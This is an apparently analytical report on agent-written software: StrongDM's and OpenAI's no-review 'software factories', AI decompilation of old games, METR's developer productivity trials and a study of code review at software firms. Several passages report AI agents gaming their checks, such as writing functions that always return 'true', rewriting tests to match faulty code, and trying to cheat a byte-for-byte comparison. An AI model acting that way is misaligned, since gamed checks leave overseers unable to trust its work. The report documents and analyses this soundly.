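People at Anthropic and OpenAI can still overrule the agents that do the research. In February 2026 three engineers at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, announced that nobody on their team writes or reads the code. Five days later OpenAI described a product that a small team had built in much the same way. Both teams rely on automatic checks instead of human reviewers. Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can check an agent's work far more exactly, because they can compare it with the original program.

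### StrongDM's two rules

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. People write specifications and test scenarios, and agents write the code, run it and revise it until the results are good enough. McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, calls this method a software factory. He started the team in July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. He traces the idea to a new version of Claude 3.5 in late 2024, which could work on a long programming task without accumulating mistakes that broke the program.

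McCarthy adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use could still improve its factory. Over 250 working days, $1,000 a day comes to $250,000 a year per engineer, or $750,000 for the team of three. Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, puts the cost at $20,000 a month per engineer in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

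At the benchmark, model use for an engineer earning $150,000 costs 1.7 times her salary, which brings her total cost to $400,000. For the company to break even, she must produce about 2.7 times as much accepted work as an engineer on the same pay without AI. In the refund example, the agent sped up the whole feature 2.2 times with review and 3.8 times without it, so at this salary the factory would pay for itself only if the company removed review. At a salary of $250,000, she would need to produce only twice as much, and the company could keep the reviewer.

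The benchmark measures spending, though, so a team could meet it with agents that keep repeating work without making progress. It looks less eccentric than it did in February, now that large daily computing bills are normal for OpenAI's researchers.

### What takes the reviewer's place

A colleague who reviews the refund feature checks the code against the specification and thinks about what customers and other systems will do with the feature. She also looks for security holes and asks whether anyone could change the code next year. StrongDM covers some of this work in other ways.

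The specification has to be unusually detailed, since nobody will correct the code afterwards. The team released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory, without any code. According to Willison, it published three documents describing the program and suggested that readers give them to their own coding agents. With a specification like this, a reviewer doesn't have to work out what the author meant to build, but it doesn't help with facts that its writers forgot. A reviewer might remember such a fact on seeing the code, but nobody in the factory reads it.

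The team first relied on ordinary tests stored with the code, but agents soon took shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" passes a narrow test, but in software that decides who may log in, it could admit everybody. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios that each describe, from start to finish, how somebody would use the software, and often kept them where the coding agents could not see them. Autoresearch protects its evaluation file for the same reason.

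Scenarios replace trying out the software by hand as a user would, and Willison compares them to aggressive testing by an outside team. They can't catch problems they don't cover, including those exposed by unusual attacks. They may also become less secret over time if agents revise the code after every failed scenario, because the agents learn something about the hidden scenarios from each failure, unless the team keeps some back for a final test.

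Much of the team's software has AI inside it, so the same request can produce different results on different runs. A simple pass or fail suits this badly. The team uses a score that it calls satisfaction, with a language model as the judge:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

The score replaces the reviewer's judgment that the software is good enough, but it doesn't measure how serious a failure is. Suppose the team runs 100 scenarios ten times each and gets a score of 99%. Ten scenarios may have failed once each, which users might hardly notice. Or one scenario may have failed every time, and it might be the one that checks that a dismissed employee can't log in. A reviewer would stop the release for that, so the team would need a separate rule to block releases with serious failures, whatever the average score.

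The software also has to work with other companies' services. The team built working copies of six of them: Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, agents built each copy from the public documentation of the service's programming interface. Taylor's standard for a copy was full compatibility with the popular libraries people use to connect to the real service. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies without hitting usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

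A reviewer can only imagine what happens when Okta stops responding halfway through a login, so testing the software against a copy of Okta is a better way to check for this kind of failure. Somebody still has to check that each copy behaves like the real service, especially after the provider changes the service.

None of these checks tests whether the code is well organised. McCarthy's team may not mind, because only agents will read it, but OpenAI's experience suggests that messy code causes problems for agents too.

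### A million lines at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers at OpenAI, later seven, built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote about a million lines. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people at the company used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though nobody built a second version that way to compare.

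As the agents wrote more code, the engineers could no longer test all of it. Lopopolo writes that "our bottleneck became human QA [quality assurance] capacity". The team therefore gave the agents the tools a human tester would use. Each agent could start its own copy of the application, click through it in a browser and read its logs. It could record a video of a bug, fix the bug and record a second video showing the fix. Engineers could also ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent would measure the startup time itself.

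This removed people from one step, but much of the team's other work was closer to repairing the interface. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and information. The agents could not access design decisions that engineers made in Slack, so the team began writing them into the repository. One huge instruction file failed because it took up context the agents needed for the task and soon went out of date. A guide of about 100 lines, with pointers to longer documents, worked better.

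People at OpenAI can review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. People set priorities, turn users' complaints into acceptance criteria and validate the outcomes, while agents escalate decisions that need judgment. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's account that shares its title, supports this division of labour, arguing that a good set-up directs human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it.

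Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, so for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up the code. The team later wrote its preferences down as mechanical rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know how well such a codebase will stay coherent over several years, and warns that the results may not carry over to teams that haven't made a similar investment.

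The team merges changes with few required checks because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces few changes. But the volume of changes matters less than who a fault would harm. A fault in an internal tool annoys a colleague, who reports it, and an agent fixes it within the hour. If a fault in StrongDM's software lets an intruder steal data, a quick fix will not get the data back.

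### What has become of the factories

StrongDM now belongs to Delinea, another access security company. Delinea (2026) announced the agreement on January 15, three weeks before McCarthy published his account, and completed the purchase on March 5. It is unclear whether the factory still operates under its old rules. The sale is weak evidence of whether the method works, because Delinea bought a whole company with an established product.

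Delinea's later plans include more human approval. Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, describes a joint offering for AI software factories with "human-gated deployment" and an audit trail that links every critical automated action to a verified person. That would be compatible with StrongDM's rules, since a person can approve a release without reading any code. *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Delinea also began using Claude Mythos 5.1 in September to look for flaws in its own security software. If Delinea published the flaws and separated those in the factory's code from those in code that people wrote, it could provide the comparison that is still missing.

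OpenAI never named its product, so outsiders can't easily follow what happened to it, but the idea has spread. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) presents an open-source software factory that can work for hours by itself, and reports that its makers use it for much of their daily engineering. Anthropic now sells a partial version. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November the company launched a set of agents that review pull requests.

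Almost all the evidence about results still comes from the teams themselves. Willison saw working demonstrations at StrongDM, and the team has published one program of about 32,000 lines that anyone can inspect, but neither shows how often its software fails in use. Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) gives some of the most useful figures. The team merged 31 pull requests in April and 931 in November. It needed seven hotfixes (urgent repairs to live software) for defects in August and one in November. It consistently spends more on automatic testing than on AI.

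Reviewing 931 changes at 20 minutes each would take 310 hours, nearly all the time two people work in a month. One urgent defect in 931 changes is a rate of about 0.1%. Hotfixes cover only the defects that somebody noticed and had to fix immediately, so the true rate is surely higher. Even at 1%, it would be below the 3.3% at which a two-hour review becomes worthwhile in the refund example.

That example assumed that an escaped defect causes a loss of 100 hours. At a 1% defect rate, with a reviewer who catches 60% of defects, review is worthwhile once that loss exceeds about 330 hours. A break-in through login software could easily cause a larger loss. So it may be right for the two-person team to do without full review but wrong for StrongDM, even at the same defect rate.

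### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose a specification says that contractors lose access "at the end of the contract". The coding agent and the model that judges the scenarios both interpret this as midnight in the server's time zone. If the server runs on London winter time, a contractor in Tokyo keeps access for nine hours past midnight in Tokyo. Every scenario passes, and the satisfaction score is excellent. Hiding the scenarios from the coding agent doesn't help, because it could make the same mistake without seeing them.

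Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a legal analysis of StrongDM's method, describes this circularity as a basic weakness. It argues that testing works because the tester and the code's author make different assumptions. If two checks each miss 20% of defects for unrelated reasons, 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if they miss the same defects, 20% do and the second check adds nothing. Real checks fall in between, and nobody has published a figure for StrongDM's.

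This problem affects the copies of outside services less, because the client libraries that Taylor used as a standard came from outside the factory. For the scenarios, StrongDM could use a judge from a different AI company, or people who had no part in the specification. Asking a support worker in Tokyo to write ten scenarios would be cheap and wouldn't break either of the team's rules.

Defenders of the factory can reply that human reviewers also miss many problems, as the past incidents on Anthropic's website show. A reviewer with thirty changes to read by the end of the day is a weak safeguard, while a scenario that runs every hour applies the same checks each time. Stanford Law School concedes that agents may turn out to write better code than people.

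This is a good reply to anyone who treats review as a guarantee. But the checks can replace reviewers only if they catch what reviewers catch. A team could test this by giving both the same code with planted defects, including some that come from misreading the specification. Neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo reports such a test.

### Who answers for a failure

Suppose StrongDM's software lets an intruder in because of an error in code that nobody read. Stanford Law School asks whether the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product would be liable. It argues that existing law on product liability, professional licensing and warranties was not written for software that no person has reviewed.

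The customer probably faces less uncertainty than this suggests, because it bought the product from StrongDM and would go to StrongDM first, whoever or whatever wrote the code. The contract is a bigger obstacle to recovering losses. According to the analysis, software companies still use the disclaimers they used when dozens of engineers read every line, so the customer may recover very little in either case. Such a contract gives the vendor the same incentive to drop review as the online shop had.

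Disclosure would not help much yet. A vendor could truthfully say that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and that the satisfaction score was above the threshold. The customer could not assess this information, because there is no standard for a sufficient score and no audit covers this kind of testing. Stanford Law School suggests that vendors could offer warranties tied to such scores, but doubts that they will soon, because insurers have no category for this risk and investors would see the warranty as extra liability.

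The greatest worry about software that no human writes or reviews is that after a failure nobody will know why it happened or how to fix it. An agent can search a million lines of code for the cause, so the loss of understanding may be smaller in practice. But if the agent's explanation is wrong in the same way as its code, somebody has to be able to notice. Osmani (2026), in *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, therefore wants every factory to have an owner. Delinea's approval keys would at least identify who approved a release, but blaming a person who didn't understand it does nothing to prevent the failure.

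### Games that come with the answer

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine code that a computer can run, and most of the names and explanations are lost in the process. Decompilation means working back from the finished program to readable source code. In a matching decompilation, the new source code must produce exactly the same machine code as the original when compiled with the same compiler and settings. A tool compares the two, and the match fails if even one byte differs.

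Comparing the agent's output with the original game is a far better check than a satisfaction score. People finished the game years ago, so it can't reflect the agent's misunderstandings, and the comparison needs no judge. The comparison also shows how close a failed attempt came. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a system that reports where the first mismatch occurs and accepts a change only if the measured match improves.

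An agent can therefore work unattended. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes a loop for a Nintendo 64 game in which Claude picks one function and tries to match it. If it succeeds, it checks that the whole game still builds and saves the result. If more than ten attempts bring no progress, it should add the function to a list of difficult ones and move on. In a small trial, a stronger model matched five of seven functions on which a weaker one had given up. Lewis had earlier warned, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, that relying on an agent alone "won't get you far".

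A much larger project shows what the exact check contributes. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) recounts three months of work on a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware identifies as the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. In the first month, three agents rebuilt the code while a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable.

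Much of the code was also wrong. The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple memory access with a far slower method. The reviewing agent let this through because nobody had defined what counted as correct. Heumann had also asked for modernised code, so a deviation could pass as an improvement. When a working agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking the original game.

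The group then added an automatic comparison of each function with the original. The agents tried to cheat it at first, Tom's Hardware reports, but by October 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. The group also changed its instructions and the mix of models after the first month, so the improvement may not be due to the comparison alone. Still, an agent had reviewed the code throughout that first month without stopping these errors. This is a warning for a factory that depends on agents reviewing agents, particularly because the game had appeared to work.

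The project also shows that a figure like $1,000 a day means little unless the payment terms are known. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 without them. The higher range comes to roughly $2,500 a day, well above McCarthy's benchmark of $1,000.

Besides the check, the agents benefited from earlier human work and from more mature tools and models. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games that made headlines, and that AI mostly did the final part of the work. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for a test on finished programs without source code, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%.

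Even when the match is exact, people still have to judge how the code is written. Lewis, quoted in Willison (2025), says a good match should also look like something a programmer of the time would plausibly have written. Early in 2026, agents often wrote code that produced the right bytes but that no game developer would have written, and people had to correct it. The comparison shows whether the code does the same thing as the original, but people who want to learn how the game works also need to be able to read it.

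### Why decomp.dev closed its index

Many volunteers mainly wanted to learn how a game works. In 2024, a hobbyist known as Encounter opened decomp.dev, a website to track their projects, with progress bars that showed how much of each game they had matched. A medium-sized game used to take several active contributors years, and watching the bar move kept them motivated. Encounter also publishes objdiff, one of the comparison tools that made the work easier to automate.

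On October 15, 2026, Encounter announced the end of the site in its old form, because AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that outsiders were copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI, while contributing little or nothing to the originals. Others raced to release barely working PC versions from code that volunteers had spent years on. It had become impossible to keep track of which projects were led by people and which by agents. Encounter called the progress bars a "hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to burn tokens.

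The closure is narrower than the headlines suggested. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* reports that Encounter switched off the main index and stopped accepting new projects, but still tracks existing ones and keeps their pages online. Encounter doesn't see AI itself as the problem, and thinks it can speed up the work considerably if humans guide it and review the code. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the new attention even brought some sincere contributors.

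People who only want to play an old game on a new machine have gained from this, and may not care whether anyone understands the code. For the volunteers, the percentage on the progress bar used to show how much people had learned about the code, because nobody could match a function without studying it closely. Once agents could match functions, the percentage kept rising without anyone necessarily learning anything. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes Encounter's complaint that people now use the word "decomp" for any PC version, when the communities had always seen decompilation primarily as research.

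decomp.dev could have set its own standard for a good decompilation, for instance by requiring that someone be able to explain the code. That would have brought back human review, but Encounter ran the site alone and had neither the energy nor the wish to impose such a standard on hundreds of projects.

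## METR's trials of developers with and without AI

Lopopolo could only estimate how much time agents had saved his team at OpenAI. METR, the evaluation organisation, ran two trials that measured how long developers took with and without AI. In the first, in early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down, though they believed it was speeding them up. The models used are now obsolete, so this result is of only historical interest. By the second trial, so many developers disliked working without AI that METR could not trust its figures.

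### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who knew their projects very well. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bug fixes and features and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. Here the developers fixed the list before the coin flip, so the trial could simply compare times:

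change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

When AI was allowed, the developers could choose whether to use it. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Every change went through the project's normal code review, and the recorded time included any corrections the reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the developers estimated that the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and the 19% figure is adjusted for this.

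Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%, which was about 40 percentage points off the measured change. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take long, so they weren't simply bad at judging time. Some said working with AI took less effort, which people may easily mistake for taking less time.

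### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reading its output. They were also idle slightly more often.

Developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without either, the task would still take about 103 minutes. On these figures, dropping the human check would not have made the developers faster than they were without AI, even before counting the defects the check would have caught.

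Much of the trouble came from the quality of the model's suggestions. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the model's code. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before deleting everything and starting again by hand.

The developers contributed to the slowdown by misjudging how AI affected their speed, not by misjudging the code. They could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they didn't notice that it did. Lack of practice is a less likely explanation, since developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others.

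Limited communication between developer and model also played a part. One developer knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, and found this kind of knowledge "very hard to give" to the model as context. A better interface might have let the developer point at the line and object as soon as the model changed it, or a better model might have worked out the reason from the rest of the code. The trial didn't vary the interface or the model, so it can't show how much improving either would have helped.

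The developers' expertise also put AI at a disadvantage. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, whereas one developer using an unfamiliar programming tool thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the 19% slowdown to new projects or unfamiliar code.

### The second trial

METR (2026) reports on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The design was much the same, but the pay was $50 an hour, and many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

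| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means that the work took less time, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. If the 18% estimate is accurate, a returning developer could finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. But both intervals for the second trial include zero, so the figures are compatible with no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that had presented the 18% as a proven boost.

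METR considers the data unreliable mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before turned the study down because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay probably made these problems worse.

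Leaving out even one task can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that an agent finishes in two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of half. If she withholds the long task, the measured saving is 5%.

METR therefore thinks that the true gain for these developers was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This is plausible, but developers chose which tasks to withhold based on how much they expected AI to help, and the first trial had shown that such expectations could be very wrong. Developers may also refuse to work without AI because it makes the work easier, even if it doesn't make them faster.

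TFD's outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates that AI saved developers 6% of their time across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests developers were at least roughly right about where AI would help more, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. A rough adjustment for missing tasks and developers raises the overall saving to 20%, but TFD doesn't offer this as a best guess because it assumes that half the sample is missing and resembles the cases where AI helped most.

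### One developer, several agents

Some developers told METR that they could no longer say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. When tasks overlap, "time per task" has several meanings, so more honest timekeeping would not solve this problem.

Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take an hour by hand. She spends ten minutes specifying the first and starts an agent, then does the same for the second. Each agent runs for 40 minutes, and she needs ten minutes to review each result. Each task takes an hour from start to finish, so by that measure AI saves nothing. But she finishes both in 70 minutes instead of 120, a saving of 42%, and works for only 40 of those minutes, 67% less than by hand.

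She is also free for half an hour in the middle. If she uses it for a task that the coin flip assigned to work without AI, the agents may interrupt her and make that task take longer too. The trial's method assumes that one person works on one task at a time, which fits an assistant that suggests code while the developer watches. When developers delegate work to agents, much of the benefit comes from doing several things at once, and a trial that measures each task separately can miss it.

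METR (2026) also tried measuring agents from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if a person was using several agents.

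The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure kept an average of at least 2.3 main agents running, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The model usually estimated longer times than people did, and the transcripts leave out work for which nobody used the agent. The method also counts time in ten-minute windows, so someone who silently reads an agent's code for half an hour and then types "looks good" may add only ten minutes to the count. It can therefore miss the review time that matters most in a dispute about human bottlenecks.

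METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would accommodate those who run several agents at once, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users and need more participants for a clear result. A trial to inform the choice between removing people and improving their interface could give everyone AI and vary only how they work with it. Nobody would have to give up their agents, and the researchers could count all the human hours and accepted changes over a week instead of timing single tasks.

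### Faster work on less valuable things

Even a perfect measurement of time would not show how much the extra work is worth. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, with each document or pull request taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. Her old day's work now takes six hours, so she is 33% more productive on her old tasks. If she keeps splitting her time equally, she produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours before, so she is 50% more productive on her new tasks.

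The gain in value should lie between the two, provided she divides her time sensibly. METR uses this formula as an example:

value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests)

The value then rises by 41%. The gaps between the three figures widen as AI gets faster. In a second example, where a pull request takes one hour instead of five, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

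METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. In a small sample from the transcript study, one person would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without it. Reports based on what people now produce will therefore tend to overstate the gain from AI. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimate of the engineering effort behind Codex's output.

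Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both could be true, because the survey respondents were different people from those in the trial and did different work. Still, METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven people with the most extreme answers, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

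This is also a reason to be careful with the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because people answer such questions so inaccurately.

### What models can do alone

METR's measurements of models working by themselves show much clearer progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's earlier chart, horizons doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR updated the chart with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows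 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

It is tempting to conclude that the productivity question is settled. But a time horizon leaves out the hours people spend specifying and checking. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task that would take her T hours, recognises any failure, and then does the task herself. With a success rate of p, delegation saves her time on average only if

hours to specify + hours to check < p × T

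For a 20-hour task and a success rate of one half, the developer saves time on average only if specifying the task and checking the result take less than 10 hours in total. If specifying takes two hours and checking takes three, she saves five hours on average. If checking takes nine hours because she has to reconstruct what the agent did, she loses an hour on average, even though the model and its time horizon are the same.

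Agents can also succeed in a test without succeeding in a project. In 2025 METR found that they often wrote code that scored well but wasn't ready for use because of its formatting, quality or test coverage, according to *Investigación*, METR's index of its research. In April 2026 it reported that agents could rebuild a 16,000-line program, a job it classed as taking weeks. In that task, the existing program supplied the answer, as the original game does in decompilation. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers.

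Models do less well when the work depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that, for the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models worked alone, so the results don't show whether METR's staff would have designed better tests with a model's help.

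## Code review at hundreds of software firms

METR timed individual developers on individual tasks. At a firm, colleagues also have to approve a change before customers can use it, so the firm may gain much less than the developer. The Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) tried to measure the firm's gain by following hundreds of software firms before and after the firms adopted AI coding tools. They conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that code review becomes the bottleneck.

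In August they reported that firms with coding agents wrote 30% more code but did not finish significantly more work. In the November 14 version, which covers five more months, they report 44% more code and about 14% more finished work, though the increase in finished work is only borderline significant. Headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) are based on the August version and are already somewhat out of date.

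### Comparing early and late adopters

The data come from Jellyfish, which makes software that firms use to track their engineering teams' work. Jellyfish combines staff records, code changes on services such as GitHub, tasks in planning tools such as Jira, calendar entries, and records of who used GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review the scientific content.

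A simple before-and-after comparison would credit agents with everything else that changed at the same time, including ordinary growth. Chen and Stratton therefore use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which takes advantage of the fact that firms adopted agents at different times:

effect = change at firms that adopted − change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted

For example, suppose firm A gets its agents in March, while firm B's lawyers don't approve the contract until September. Between February and June, A goes from 100 pull requests a month to 150, and B goes from 100 to 110. B's increase of 10 is used to estimate how much A would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect is 40 pull requests a month. After September, B also counts as an adopter and is compared with firms that adopt even later.

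The design assumes that without agents, early and late adopters would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton defend this by arguing that a firm buying software has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a pilot, and that the time this takes plausibly has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

The assumption fails if a firm buys agents because it is about to launch a big product. The launch would have raised its output anyway, so the estimate would be too high. Comparing the firms' output trends before adoption can reveal earlier differences, but not the effect of a plan that starts in the same month as the agents. The estimate would be too low if firm B's developers were already using AI on private accounts while the lawyers deliberated. The comparison group also shrinks as more firms adopt, so estimates for the most recent months, which are the most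 interesting, probably rest on the fewest comparisons.

The next table compares the two versions. The November results come from Woodruff's summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
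| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Recorded work events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Resolved Jira issues | not significant, at most +12% | +14%, borderline |

The November estimate for resolved issues (13.7% before rounding) is just above the top of the range in the August version. Agents improved rapidly during the added months, which may explain the increase. But the number of work events rose by almost half, even though the period grew by only about 8% and the number of firms fell. The sample or the counting method must also have changed, so newer models may not account for all of the increase.

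### From lines of code to finished issues

A firm resolves a Jira issue when the code for it goes into use, so resolved issues are a fair measure of finished work. Dividing their rise by the rise in code gives the pass-through:

13.7% / 44% ≈ 31%

Starting from pull requests instead, it is 38%. Either way, most of the gain disappears before it reaches a customer.

Even 31% may overstate how much of the agents' gain passed through, because firms also moved labour from coding to review. Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If less coding labour produced 44% more code, then code per hour of coding rose by about 86%, and only 16% of that gain passed through.

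The evidence that review is at fault comes from changes in review itself. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once started. In the August data, the share of pull requests for which a reviewer requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%. Low pass-through alone doesn't prove that review is at fault. By Amdahl's law, coding that is 86% faster would raise output by 14% if coding took about a quarter of the total effort, even if no other step got slower.

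Because developers submit more pull requests and each takes longer to approve, more are open at once. The average number open equals the number submitted per day times the days until approval, so it rose to about 2.1 times its old level (1.357 × 1.561). A developer who used to have two changes waiting now has about four, and must remember what each was for when the comments arrive.

However, a longer wait doesn't by itself reduce output. If every change takes three days to approve instead of two, just as many are released each week after the initial delay. Output suffers when developers abandon or redo changes, or when people spend time reviewing that they would have spent on something new. The shift of labour is the best evidence that this is happening. If the hours moved from coding to review, review went from about a third of the combined time to half. Engineers probably won't welcome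 this, since *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review.

The firms seem to have reassigned people more than they dismissed them. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after firms adopted agents. The estimate for engineers was also near zero but much less precise, so they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

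The issue count may miss some finished work, because someone who has an idea and a working version an hour later may never open a Jira issue for it. Issues could also have become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked for this in August by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

### Did review get stricter?

The day before reading the November version, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it unread. He withdrew the claim because reviewers in the study comment more, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. If they stayed level while code rose by 44%, reports per line fell by about 30%. But bug reports come late and are a poor measure of how serious the bugs were. The study has no data on outages, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most.

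The extra comments are weaker evidence of stricter review than they appear. AI tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments at these firms by March 2026. If the count includes AI comments, and AI wrote hardly any before, comments written by people rose by only about 6% per pull request. Review labour per pull request also rose by about 6%. The doubling in requests for changes is stronger evidence, since each request sends the work back to its author.

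Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) is less reassuring. It covers 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 code repositories and reports that 62% of approvals contained no words, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same repositories in 2022. Reviewers had requested changes on only one merged pull request in 23. Reviewsaur has an interest in this result because it sells a tool that quizzes people on code before they approve it. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and only 509 approvals came faster than anyone could have read the change.

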